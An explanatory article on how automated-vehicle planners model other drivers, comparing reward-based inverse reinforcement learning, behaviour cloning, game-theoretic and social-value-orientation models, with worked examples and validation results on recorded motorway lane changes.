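# Modelling other road users by their objectives or by their recorded behaviour

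## What a driving system needs to know about other road users

An automated vehicle shares the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whose intentions it cannot observe directly. To choose a safe path, it must forecast where each of them will be over the next few seconds, and engineers build computer models of human behaviour to make these forecasts. Some models are based on the assumption that road users have objectives, such as a quick trip, a smooth ride or a safe distance from others, and compute which actions would serve those objectives. Others are trained on recordings of what people did in similar situations and reproduce that behaviour, with no assumption about people's reasons.

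A motorway merge shows what such a model has to provide. R is an automated car coming down the ramp, and M is a human-driven car in the nearest lane of the main road. The gap ahead of M is just long enough for R, but M is travelling a little faster than the vehicle in front, so the gap is closing, and R is running out of ramp. If M's driver eases off, R fits in ahead of M. If R brakes, M passes and R joins behind. If neither gives way, both cars reach the same piece of road at the same time.

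*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of interaction that fits the ramp: at least two road users behave as they do because both may be about to occupy the same space at the same time. Two drivers on different arms of a crossroads with traffic lights do not usually interact in this sense, because the lights determine who goes, but nothing determines who goes on the ramp. Traffic law forbids the collision, but it does not tell drivers how to cooperate or compete for a gap, as Wang and colleagues point out for lane changes in congested traffic.

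### Why the forecast has to depend on R's own move

The simplest forecast for M is that it keeps its lane and its speed. On that forecast the gap closes whatever R does, so R's planning software finds no safe way in, and R brakes and waits at the end of the ramp. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes how treating people as moving obstacles leads to cars that never manage to merge onto a highway, or that get stuck at four-way stops. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. A more precise forecast of the same kind does not solve it, because the forecast still leaves out M's reaction to R, the one thing that could open the gap. R's planner needs a separate forecast of M for each thing R might do.

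How much a planner gains from predicting other cars' responses to its own manoeuvres depends on the traffic. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, built a planner that makes a separate forecast of the surrounding cars for each manoeuvre it considers. They then made the forecasts independent of the manoeuvre and left the rest of the planner unchanged. In 30 simulated lane-change scenes, the score fell by 4.36 points from 89.07, mainly because the car made slower progress. In the same scenes, a learned forecast that ignored the car's own plan did no better than simply extending every other car's current motion. These lane-change results come from a small sample. On a general collection of hard scenes, making the forecasts independent of the manoeuvre made almost no difference (the score rose by 0.14).

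The opposite error is to assume that only one driver responds to the other, a common simplification that *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) calls "one-way interaction". The assumption is reasonable when one car follows another down a road, but in a merge both drivers influence each other. A planner that models M as only reacting to R will predict that M makes room whenever R pushes in. But M's driver is also guessing what R will do, and may guess that R will stop.

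### Planning, simulation and judgement after a crash

The most obvious use of a model of M is to plan R's next move, where a mistake can mean a collision or a car that blocks the ramp. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, simulated a merge very like this one. They ran each of five planners 20 times, and the approaching car's willingness to yield varied between runs. All five planners used the same prediction network and the same method of optimising the route, so they differed only in how they used the forecasts. The planner with a fixed forecast took 11.5 seconds on average to merge, ended up nearly 15 metres from the other car, and still collided in 10% of runs. Three planners that took some account of the merging car's plan were faster but collided in 15 to 25% of runs, because they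 overestimated how readily the other car would yield. One of these three considered only the most likely reaction to each plan.

The planner that Mustafa and colleagues propose had no collisions and took 8.3 seconds. For each candidate plan, it draws several possible reactions and weighs the risk of a collision across all of them. It can also have R edge towards the gap to see whether M's driver is inclined to yield, while R can still back out. With 20 runs, a collision rate of 10% means only two collisions, so the ranking of the weaker planners is unreliable, but the two kinds of failure are clear. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) had raised the second kind years earlier, observing that cars were becoming more aggressive as their planners began to treat driving as a game in which each side influences the other. If R's model predicts that M will always brake to avoid a crash, R's best plan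 is always to cut in.

Developers also need models of M to fill a simulator, since they cannot try out every version of R's software on real ramps. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report that the popular simulators typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. Both methods can give wrong test results. A replayed M follows its old path even after R has taken the gap, and drives into R in a crash that an attentive human would not have caused. An M that brakes for R by rule lets R pass a test that it should fail, and every car that runs the software then has the fault. R's planner needs to model only the particular M beside it, but a simulator has to produce courteous, pushy and distracted drivers in realistic proportions. Rahmani and colleagues say that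 rule-based models struggle with this variation between individuals. The collision rates in the merge experiment also depend on it, since the cars that yielded or refused to yield were simulated.

Judging a crash or near miss requires a model of what a competent person would have done, rather than a prediction of what a person will do. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, uses two such models. NIEON estimates when a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict might react to a threat. The newer Reference Driver (ReD), which Waymo developed with TU Delft, simulates more of the process, including how a "careful and competent" driver revises beliefs about other road users, anticipates trouble, and chooses between braking and swerving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's system with NIEON in reconstructions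 of fatal collisions. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for NIEON.

A mistake in this use distorts blame. A reference driver who reacts too slowly makes the machine look better than it is, and one who reacts too fast makes it look at fault for crashes that nobody would have avoided. The choice of question matters as much as the reaction time, as a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 showed. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a nine-year-old crossing quickly between stopped vehicles in a school zone, into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the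 speed at contact at under 6 mph and cited the company's model, which estimated about 14 mph for a fully attentive human "in this same situation". Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so by that estimate the human driver would have hit the child with more than five times the energy.

However, the estimate takes the situation as given. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". That could include the seconds before the child appeared, and whether a careful driver would have passed a queue of cars near a school at 17 mph. A model of last-second reactions is no help in judging that. Waymo says ReD can represent this earlier, anticipatory part of driving. If so, ReD would be the more relevant benchmark, but Waymo would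 still have helped to write the standard used to judge its own cars.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

All of these models share a few terms. The state, s, is everything the model takes into account at one moment: the positions and speeds of R and M, the length of the gap, and how much ramp remains. An action, a, is what a road user does next, either a precise amount of acceleration and steering or a broader choice such as easing off. A trajectory is the path a road user takes over several seconds through a series of actions. A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A reward function scores what happens at each moment, typically by adding up progress, comfort and distance from others, with a weight on each that sets how much it counts.

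In Dragan's formulation, the human's reward at each step depends on the state, the human's action and the robot's action, and the human's total reward is the sum over all steps up to a horizon. R can influence M because M's reward depends partly on what R does. If R moves into the gap, holding speed would bring M uncomfortably close to R's bumper, so the reward for holding speed drops and easing off becomes the better choice.

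An objective-based model of M follows that reasoning. It gives M's driver a reward function, whose weights engineers usually infer from recorded driving (inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL), and computes which of M's actions score well against each plan that R is considering. Dragan describes a version in which M's driver treats R's plan as fixed and responds to it in the best way. An automated car planning with this model would sometimes merge in front of a person because the model predicted that the person would slow down. At an intersection, it sometimes began to back up, which made it safer for the human driver to go first. This signal came from calculating how the other driver would respond; nobody had programmed it.

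Behaviour cloning learns the policy directly. Rahmani and colleagues define it as taking recorded states, each paired with the action a person took, and adjusting a policy until its outputs match those actions as closely as possible. A clone of M predicts that M will ease off if drivers in M's position mostly eased off when a car on the ramp was this close. It doesn't estimate how much those drivers want to avoid a near miss, but its predictions can still respond to R's plans. SMART, the prediction network in both the INTERACT planner and the merge experiment, learns from recorded traffic to predict each road user's next short stretch of movement from everything that has happened so far. After every half-second step, Distelzweig and colleagues overwrite R's predicted movement with its planned movement, so that the next prediction for M starts from a scene in which R has moved as planned.

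Both families can learn from the same recordings. Some come from drones that hover over a junction or a stretch of motorway and film every vehicle from above. Others come from cars fitted with cameras and other sensors. These cars travel much further but record only what is visible from the road. Rahmani and colleagues track datasets that include the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Argoverse and nuPlan.

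### The noisy-rational formula

An objective-based model that expected M's driver to choose the best action every time would fail at the first lapse of attention. Most such models therefore make better actions more likely without making them certain. The usual formula is

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

where Q(s,a) is the total reward that the driver can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available action a′. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the driver picks the best-scoring action. The literature calls this model noisy-rational, noisily optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

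Suppose R has drawn level with the gap and is signalling. M's driver can ease off, hold speed or accelerate, with expected totals of 2, 1 and 0 respectively. At β = 1, the exponentials of these totals are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probability of each option.

| M's action | Q | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
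| Hold speed | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The scores affect the probabilities only through their differences. An advantage of one point makes an action 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at β = 2. If R hangs back near the top of the ramp, holding speed scores 2 for M's driver and easing off scores 1. The probability that M eases off then falls from 0.67 to 0.24 at β = 1, and from 0.87 to 0.12 at β = 2. R's planner would compare these probabilities when deciding whether to move up.

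The formula is appealing partly because a single number covers the whole range from random choice to perfect optimisation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds a theoretical justification, which is that this distribution has the maximum entropy of all those that match certain facts about observed behaviour, so it assumes as little else as possible. The formula also works in reverse, since each action a driver takes makes some explanations of that driver more probable and others less. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019) uses it this way to let a car learn about its surroundings from other drivers. If M brakes for no visible reason, for example, R can raise its estimate of the probability that there is something on the road that R has not detected.

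The formula's probabilities depend on how the modeller lists the options. If "ease off" is split into two nearly identical actions, braking lightly and braking very slightly harder, each with a score of 2, the total probability that M gives way at β = 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.80, although nothing about the driver has changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people behave like this. Participants chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. When two more routes appeared on the right, similar to the one already there, the formula predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. The paper's alternative, which discounts options that resemble one another, predicted 47.5%, and the data were consistent with it. The experiment was small and did not involve traffic, but acceleration and steering vary continuously, so every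 driving model contains many near-duplicate actions, and the modeller has to decide how finely to divide them before fitting any weights.

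## How to infer a driver's objective from recorded driving

In inverse reinforcement learning, the modeller searches for the reward weights that would have made the recorded actions of M's driver most likely under the noisy-rational formula. The modeller then uses the formula with those weights to predict what the driver will do next.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applies the whole procedure to ordinary motorway traffic. Its recordings cover 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and come from NGSIM, a US government dataset that gives the position of every vehicle on a stretch of road ten times a second. NGSIM is a standard source for such research, so results from different groups often come from the same few stretches of road.

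### From recorded paths to reward weights

The modeller begins by choosing features, which are the things a driver might care about, expressed as numbers. Huang and colleagues use speed to represent progress, and forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to represent comfort. Two risk features grow as the time gap to the car in front or behind shrinks, another marks a collision, and the last adds up how hard other drivers would have to brake because of the manoeuvre. They divide each feature by its largest value in the data to put them all on a scale from 0 to 1. Using this list means assuming that nothing else influences the driver. If someone slows down and moves right to catch an exit, the fitted weights will make the manoeuvre look like caution or a preference for comfort, because no feature represents the driver's need to exit.

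The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

A sum implies that the features trade off at a constant rate. Huang and colleagues also assume that a driver's weights stay the same throughout the recorded stretch. They learn seven weights from the data and set the eighth, on collisions, to −10, because a fixed value gave more accurate predictions than a learned one.

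The modeller must also decide how far ahead the driver plans and which options the driver considers. Huang and colleagues assume that each driver plans five seconds ahead and chooses among 11 target speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, in up to three lanes. This gives about 30 smooth paths, one to each target, and none allows for a change of plan within the five seconds. Any such list can contain near-duplicates, which distort the probabilities given by the noisy-rational formula. In simple test environments where they knew the true reward, Bobu and colleagues inferred it more accurately with a model that accounted for the similarity between paths.

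The horizon affects what the weights mean. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (Ozkan, Rocque and Ma, 2021) uses a one-second horizon for a driver who is following another car. Braking early for a gap that will close in four seconds has little benefit within that horizon, so the model can explain early braking only in some other way, such as a preference for lower speeds.

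Other cars' behaviour also affects how good an option is. In Huang and colleagues' model, the surrounding cars keep to their recorded paths but brake according to a standard car-following formula if the driver cuts in too close. This assumes that the driver foresees almost exactly how the traffic will move.

Applied to whole paths, with β set to 1, the noisy-rational formula becomes

P(path) = exp(w·F(path)) / Σ exp(w·F(path′))

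where F(path) lists the total of each feature along the path, w·F(path) is the path's total reward, and the sum covers all the candidate paths. The best weights are those that maximise the product of these probabilities over all the recorded paths. A computer finds them in small steps. For each feature, it compares the total in the recordings with the average that the model expects under the current weights. If the driver went faster than the model expects, the weight on speed goes up. The search ends when the recorded and expected totals roughly agree. A small penalty on large weights makes the model less likely to fit the quirks of a few clips.

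Suppose a hundred drivers in M's position could either ease off or hold speed. Holding speed brings one more unit of progress and one more unit of closeness to R. Call the weight on progress p and the weight on avoiding closeness c. The formula gives odds of exp(c − p) in favour of easing off. If 73 drivers ease off and 27 hold speed, the odds are about 2.7, so c − p is about 1. Weights of c = 2 and p = 1 fit the data, but so do c = 5 and p = 4. To tell these apart, the modeller needs scenes in which drivers could make more progress without getting closer to anyone.

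### How well the fitted weights predict

To make a prediction for a new scene, the modeller generates candidate paths and applies the fitted weights to them. Huang and colleagues did this for 100 vehicles. They cut each vehicle's journey into 50 five-second clips, fitted the weights on 35 and tested them on the other 15.

| Model | Mean error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted to each driver | 2.07 m |
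| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Hand-written rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the reward models in some respects. They were scored on the closest of their three most probable paths, whereas the rules and the constant-velocity model each produced only one. The reward models were also given the recorded future of the surrounding cars. When they had to forecast those cars too, their error rose to 2.32 metres with individual weights and 2.72 metres with shared ones. Each vehicle also spent only 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch, so its 50 five-second clips must overlap, and most test clips share some seconds with training clips. This overlap probably makes the individual weights look more accurate than they are. It matters less for the shared weights, which came from only 20 vehicles, and their result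 is still impressive for a model with seven learned numbers.

Removing the feature for other drivers' braking raised the error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with individual weights, and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with shared weights. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* likewise found that a courtesy term helped explain human driving in NGSIM. These results suggest that drivers behave as if they mind inconveniencing others.

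The assumption of constant weights looks weaker. Ozkan and colleagues had a driver repeat each of nine car-following scenarios 30 times in a simulator, and the driver's speeds and accelerations varied considerably between repetitions. They therefore fitted separate weights to each three-second segment and described the driver by a distribution of weights. To predict the driver's behaviour, their model draws weights from this distribution and recalculates the best acceleration every tenth of a second. This represents the variation more faithfully, but it no longer identifies a single objective for the driver.

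### What recordings cannot settle

Some ambiguities remain however much data the modeller collects. The simplest is that recordings cannot show whether a driver cares more about everything or chooses more reliably. In the noisy-rational formula, β and the expected reward Q appear only as the product βQ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 at β = 1 would give M's driver the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 2.

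Most modellers deal with this by setting β to 1, as Huang and colleagues do. The size of the weights then reflects both how much the driver cares and how consistent the driver is, so only the ratios between them have a clear meaning. If one driver's weights are all twice another's, that doesn't show that the first driver is more afraid of a crash.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a deeper ambiguity. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. A recording shows only the combined result. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. M's decision to ease off, for example, has at least three explanations:

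| What M's driver wants | How M's driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay clear of R | Picks the best action |
| To get as close to R as possible | Picks the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Eases off automatically |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not exclude the second and third explanations, even though both seem absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any pair that reproduces a person's behaviour must specify that behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The third explanation is hardly longer than that minimum, because it consists of the behaviour plus an empty reward. A realistic account of what someone wants and where they go wrong needs a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the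 second explanation, adds very little length to any account.

The argument depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it fails in some contrived ones. They don't consider the problem hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and a modeller can build in such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite other researchers who infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, or who learn the planner by assuming it is close to noisy-rational. These methods work around the result by adding assumptions that can't be learned from recorded behaviour.

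The ambiguity does less harm when the model is used only for prediction. The argument assumes the modeller already knows what the person would do in every situation, so all the competing explanations make the same predictions. R's planner can use a prediction that M will ease off without knowing the reason. In practice, though, the recordings cover only some situations, and explanations that fit those equally well can make different predictions elsewhere. To infer an objective, driving models also fix the driver's planner in advance, usually as a noisy-rational one with a horizon of a few seconds. If M's driver holds speed because of a glance at a phone, the fitted weights will imply that the driver doesn't mind being close to R. Noise in the formula can absorb an occasional slip like this, but a repeated mistake will distort the weights.

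### Planning around the other driver's response

Up to this point, the fitted reward has served to predict one driver in given traffic. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put it inside the planner of an automated car. Theirs is the method behind Dragan's examples of merging and backing up, and it solves one optimisation problem inside another:

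u_H*(u_R) = the human plan u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the robot plan u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

u_R and u_H are sequences of steering and acceleration for the automated car and the human, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards, which depend on both sequences and the current state of the road. For each plan the automated car considers, the inner problem gives the human's best response, and the outer problem selects the plan that gives the car the highest reward given that predicted response. Sadigh (2020) explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the weights in the human's reward came from people driving in a simulator.

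The planner found other tactics too, such as blocking two lanes to make a person move to a third. In a user study, real people responded to the car's plans broadly as Sadigh and colleagues intended, which is good evidence that the model can predict people's reactions well enough to influence them. It is weaker evidence about traffic, because the method assumes that M's driver knows R's plan over the whole horizon and treats it as settled, and a driver in traffic may not know what R is about to do.

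It also needs the right weights for the particular person in the other car. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, replace the perfectly optimal human with a noisily optimal one and let the car learn about the driver as the encounter unfolds. The car starts with a probability for each possible set of weights, such as those of an attentive or a distracted driver, and updates the probabilities after each action it observes. It can also act in order to learn. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues gives the reward for this as

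r = H(b now) − H(b next) + λ·r_goal

where b is the car's belief about the driver, H is entropy (a measure of how uncertain that belief is), and λ sets how much the car's ordinary goal counts. A move that is likely to reveal something about M therefore earns a reward of its own. The car might inch forward at an intersection, for example, much as Mustafa and colleagues' planner edges towards a gap. Deliberate probing of this kind worked significantly better than merely watching.

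### Nash and Stackelberg games

In Sadigh and colleagues' planner, R chooses and M responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with R as the leader and M as the follower. In a Nash game, the drivers choose simultaneously, and the solution is an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither driver would gain by switching alone. The difference can decide who goes first on the ramp. Suppose that the total rewards are as follows:

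| | M eases off | M holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| R merges | R 3, M 1 | R −10, M −10 |
| R waits | R 0, M 0 | R 1, M 2 |

If R leads, it expects M to respond to a merge by easing off, which is worth 3 to R, and to waiting by holding speed, which is worth 1. R therefore merges. If M leads, holding speed makes R wait and is worth 2 to M, while easing off is worth 1, so M holds speed. As a Nash game, the merge has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises: R merges and M eases off, or R waits and M holds speed. Both drivers need to expect the same equilibrium, but the rewards don't determine which one.

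Researchers have argued for both Stackelberg and Nash games. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, treat an optional lane change as a Stackelberg game, because the driver who wants to change lanes starts the interaction and the others respond. They add a parameter for how aggressive or inattentive each driver is. In simulation, the model produced crashes and near-crashes in proportions similar to those in a large US study of everyday driving, though Yoo and Langari acknowledge that this is only a qualitative check. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, prefer a Nash game because it is often unclear who is leading. One way to find an equilibrium is to have each driver in turn choose the best reply to the other's latest plan until the plans stop changing. That can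 take too many rounds for a moving car, so Schwarting and colleagues convert the drivers' separate problems into a single optimisation with the same local solution.

Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, predicted real merges accurately with a Nash model. The car on the ramp can merge or wait, and the car on the main road can accelerate, slow down or do neither. The payoffs combine the travel time a driver saves with the time left before a collision. The model gives a loss of safety more weight than an equal gain in efficiency, following prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. The fitting procedure tries a set of parameters, finds the equilibrium for each recorded interaction, compares it with what the two drivers did, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch.

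The model correctly predicted 434 of 471 held-out interactions on US-101 (92.1%) and 434 of 470 on I-80, near San Francisco (92.3%). Always predicting that the ramp car would wait would have been right about that car in 59% of the US-101 cases. Three older Nash models scored between 77 and 85% on the two roads. Since all four use the same kind of equilibrium, the improvement probably comes from the payoffs. However, the model has 27 payoff parameters for each road, with separate values for each combination of moves, so its payoffs are less like a short list of things drivers care about than Huang and colleagues' reward is. Because the data were split at random, the same vehicle could also be in both the fitting and the test data. Wang and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the parameters would transfer to other roads.

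An equilibrium requires each driver to anticipate the other correctly. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) relaxes this requirement with level-k reasoning. A level-0 driver follows fixed rules and ignores what others might do. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. Köprülü and Yıldız let drivers switch levels from one moment to the next. In simulated merges modelled on I-80, this produced more realistic outcomes than keeping each driver at one level.

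### Adding concern for the other driver

In the games above, each driver maximises only their own reward. Schwarting and colleagues add social value orientation (SVO), a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and others. It is an angle, φ, which enters the driver's utility as follows:

utility = cos(φ)·own reward + sin(φ)·other's reward

At 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other person's reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weights both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and considers only the other person's reward. A driver with a negative angle is competitive, and at −45° tries to maximise the difference between the two rewards.

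In the ramp example, suppose that M leads. Easing off gives M a reward of 1 and R a reward of 3, while holding speed gives M 2 and R 1. An egoistic M holds speed and a prosocial M eases off, with the switch at an SVO angle of about 27°, where tan(φ) = 1/2. If the modeller measured R's rewards in units half as large, their values would double and M would start to ease off at about 14°. The scale ambiguity in reward fitting therefore also affects the SVO angle, unless the modeller has a reason to treat the two drivers' rewards as comparable.

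Schwarting and colleagues learned reward functions from the NGSIM driving dataset by inverse reinforcement learning, then estimated each driver's social value orientation angle during the encounter. Their system predicts a path for each possible angle and assigns the highest probability to the angles whose paths are closest to what the driver did. They tested it on 92 motorway merges against a baseline in which each driver plans alone and treats the others as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

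| Prediction method | Squared position error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.00 |
| Nash game, all drivers egoistic | 0.95 |
| Nash game, best constant angle for each driver | 0.82 |
| Nash game, angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

Most of the gain came from the angle, and the game alone contributed only about 5%. The 25% reduction is in squared error, which corresponds to roughly 13% in distance. The improvement is real, but the angle is an adjustable number that the baseline lacks, and the comparison does not show whether another, such as each driver's preferred speed, would have done as well.

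The estimates also varied within a single merge. In one example, the driver on the main road first appeared egoistic and left no room, became more prosocial after a few seconds while dropping back, and returned to egoistic once the other car had merged. Across the dataset, merging drivers had more competitive angles than the others (P < 0.002). An angle that changes this much within seconds may be a good summary of what a driver is doing at the time rather than of a lasting trait. In a simulation where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other and drifted away after the merge, because a driver's movements contain no information about concern for others without an interaction.

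*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses SVO within a larger prediction system. It infers each nearby driver's angle from three seconds of movement and passes it to a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a plausible path step by step. The network also receives the automated car's planned path. Accuracy was measured by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and actual positions, using the best of several predicted paths. Over five seconds on NGSIM, the error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best of six other models. On HighD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones, it was 0.24 metres, compared with 0.31. Zhou and colleagues report that updating the angle continually made the predictions notably more accurate. Because the network itself learns from recorded paths, the results show that an inferred objective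 can be a useful input to a predictor, but not that it would be enough by itself.

The angle can be useful to the network even when its literal meaning is strange. In one merge on I-80, the estimated angle for a slow driver making room rose to about 135°. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as strong altruism, but cos(135°) is negative, so under the formula the driver preferred a worse outcome for themselves.

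## How to test an inferred objective against real drivers

Most of the accuracy figures for inferred rewards are average position errors, and a model can do well on that measure while predicting a crash. Suppose a car is overtaking a lorry with 80 centimetres between them, and a model predicts that the car will drift 90 centimetres towards the lorry. The error never exceeds 90 centimetres, less than half that of the best model in Huang and colleagues' comparison, but the predicted car hits the lorry. A model that places the car three metres too far along its own lane makes a larger error, but one that would usually matter much less for R's planning.

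In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) give a similar example and propose a two-stage test. The tester first checks whether the model makes the same manoeuvre as the human driver, such as changing lane or staying behind the car in front, and only then compares how the two carry it out, including how much room they leave.

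At the time, researchers had demonstrated planners like Sadigh and colleagues' mainly in simulators. In some of these, the other cars followed driver models that nobody had checked against real traffic for this purpose. In others, people steered from a top-down view, with no physical sense of speed or danger. Researchers can check a planner's driver model against recordings with few resources and without the danger of testing an unproven planner on a real road.

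### Manoeuvres first, margins second

Siebinga and colleagues start from recordings of ordinary traffic, preferably made without the drivers' knowledge, because people may drive differently when they know they are being recorded. The tester takes every example of a situation the planner has to handle, such as all lane changes to the left. Picking clips by hand, or keeping only cars above a certain speed, would remove some of the variation the model must handle.

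The tester then sorts the model's behaviour into categories that don't overlap, including some that never occur in the human data, such as collisions. Those cases drop out before the second stage, since nobody needs to know how smoothly a model drives into a lorry. What to measure in the second stage depends on the manoeuvre. For lane changes and car following, Siebinga and colleagues take two measures from research on human driving:

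time to collision = gap to the car in front / closing speed

time gap = gap to the car in front / own speed

If a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 25 m/s, its time to collision is six seconds and its time gap is one second. Researchers often use the inverse of time to collision, here 0.17 per second, because it rises with danger and falls to zero when the gap stops closing.

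Siebinga and colleagues recommend setting the acceptable error in a driver model separately for each planner, because a cautious planner might stay safe even with a poor model.

### A reward model replayed on 3,279 lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues applied their test to a replica of the driver model in Sadigh and colleagues' planner. The model's reward has four features: keeping to a preferred speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. The last feature is a penalty within a fixed-size zone around each other car. The zone is stretched along the road, and the penalty grows towards its centre. Siebinga and colleagues set each driver's preferred speed to the highest speed that driver reached in the recording.

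They found 5,581 single lane changes to the left in the HighD recordings. They left out moves to the right because drivers in Germany must keep right when the lane is free, and no feature represents that rule. They then fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change. The fit failed for 2,302 of them (41%), apparently because the search kept moving toward weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. The remaining 3,279 models were given a very easy test. Each one drove in the same scene it had been fitted to, started where the human had started, and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding cars.

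| What the model did | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

None of the human drivers in the sample crashed or left the road. Including failed fits, the method reproduced the human's manoeuvre in only 24% of the recorded lane changes.

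The models that did change lane left smaller safety margins than human drivers. At the moment of the lane change, their inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second, against 0.19 for the humans. At constant speeds, those values correspond to collisions in about two and five seconds. The average time gap was 0.85 seconds for the models and 1.05 for the humans. Most of the models that stayed in lane closed in on the car ahead and tailgated it, whereas human followers drift back and forth around a preferred distance. A planner that relied on such a model could accelerate beside a car that was about to move over, or hold back because the model wrongly predicted aggressive driving.

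Some of the failures occur because the reward and the horizon leave out things that matter to the driver. A driver may join a slow, crowded left lane to get past a lorry further ahead, but the benefit comes too late for the model to count it. Many of the models that collided had very low collision weights because the human driver they were fitted to had entered the fixed zone around another car.

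These results are from 2021 and concern one reward design. Each model learned from a single lane change, although Siebinga and colleagues argue that more data would have helped little because the features were at fault. A more serious limitation is that the models planned only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. Within the test's limit on sideways acceleration, a car that is driving straight can move about three centimetres to the side in that time, so no model compared a complete lane change with staying in its lane. Huang and colleagues' drivers plan five seconds ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which fits the behaviour of 47 people in a motorway overtaking game, considers horizons from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The replicated model also always takes the best-scoring action, without allowing for noise. The crash rate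 is therefore stronger evidence against this combination of reward and horizon than against inferred objectives in general, though Siebinga and colleagues expect other rewards with similar distance-based collision features to fail in the same way.

### Newer validations

Such checks did not become routine. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) still found a substantial gap between developing these planners and studying how people interact with automated cars. A few models from 2026 have undergone more demanding tests.

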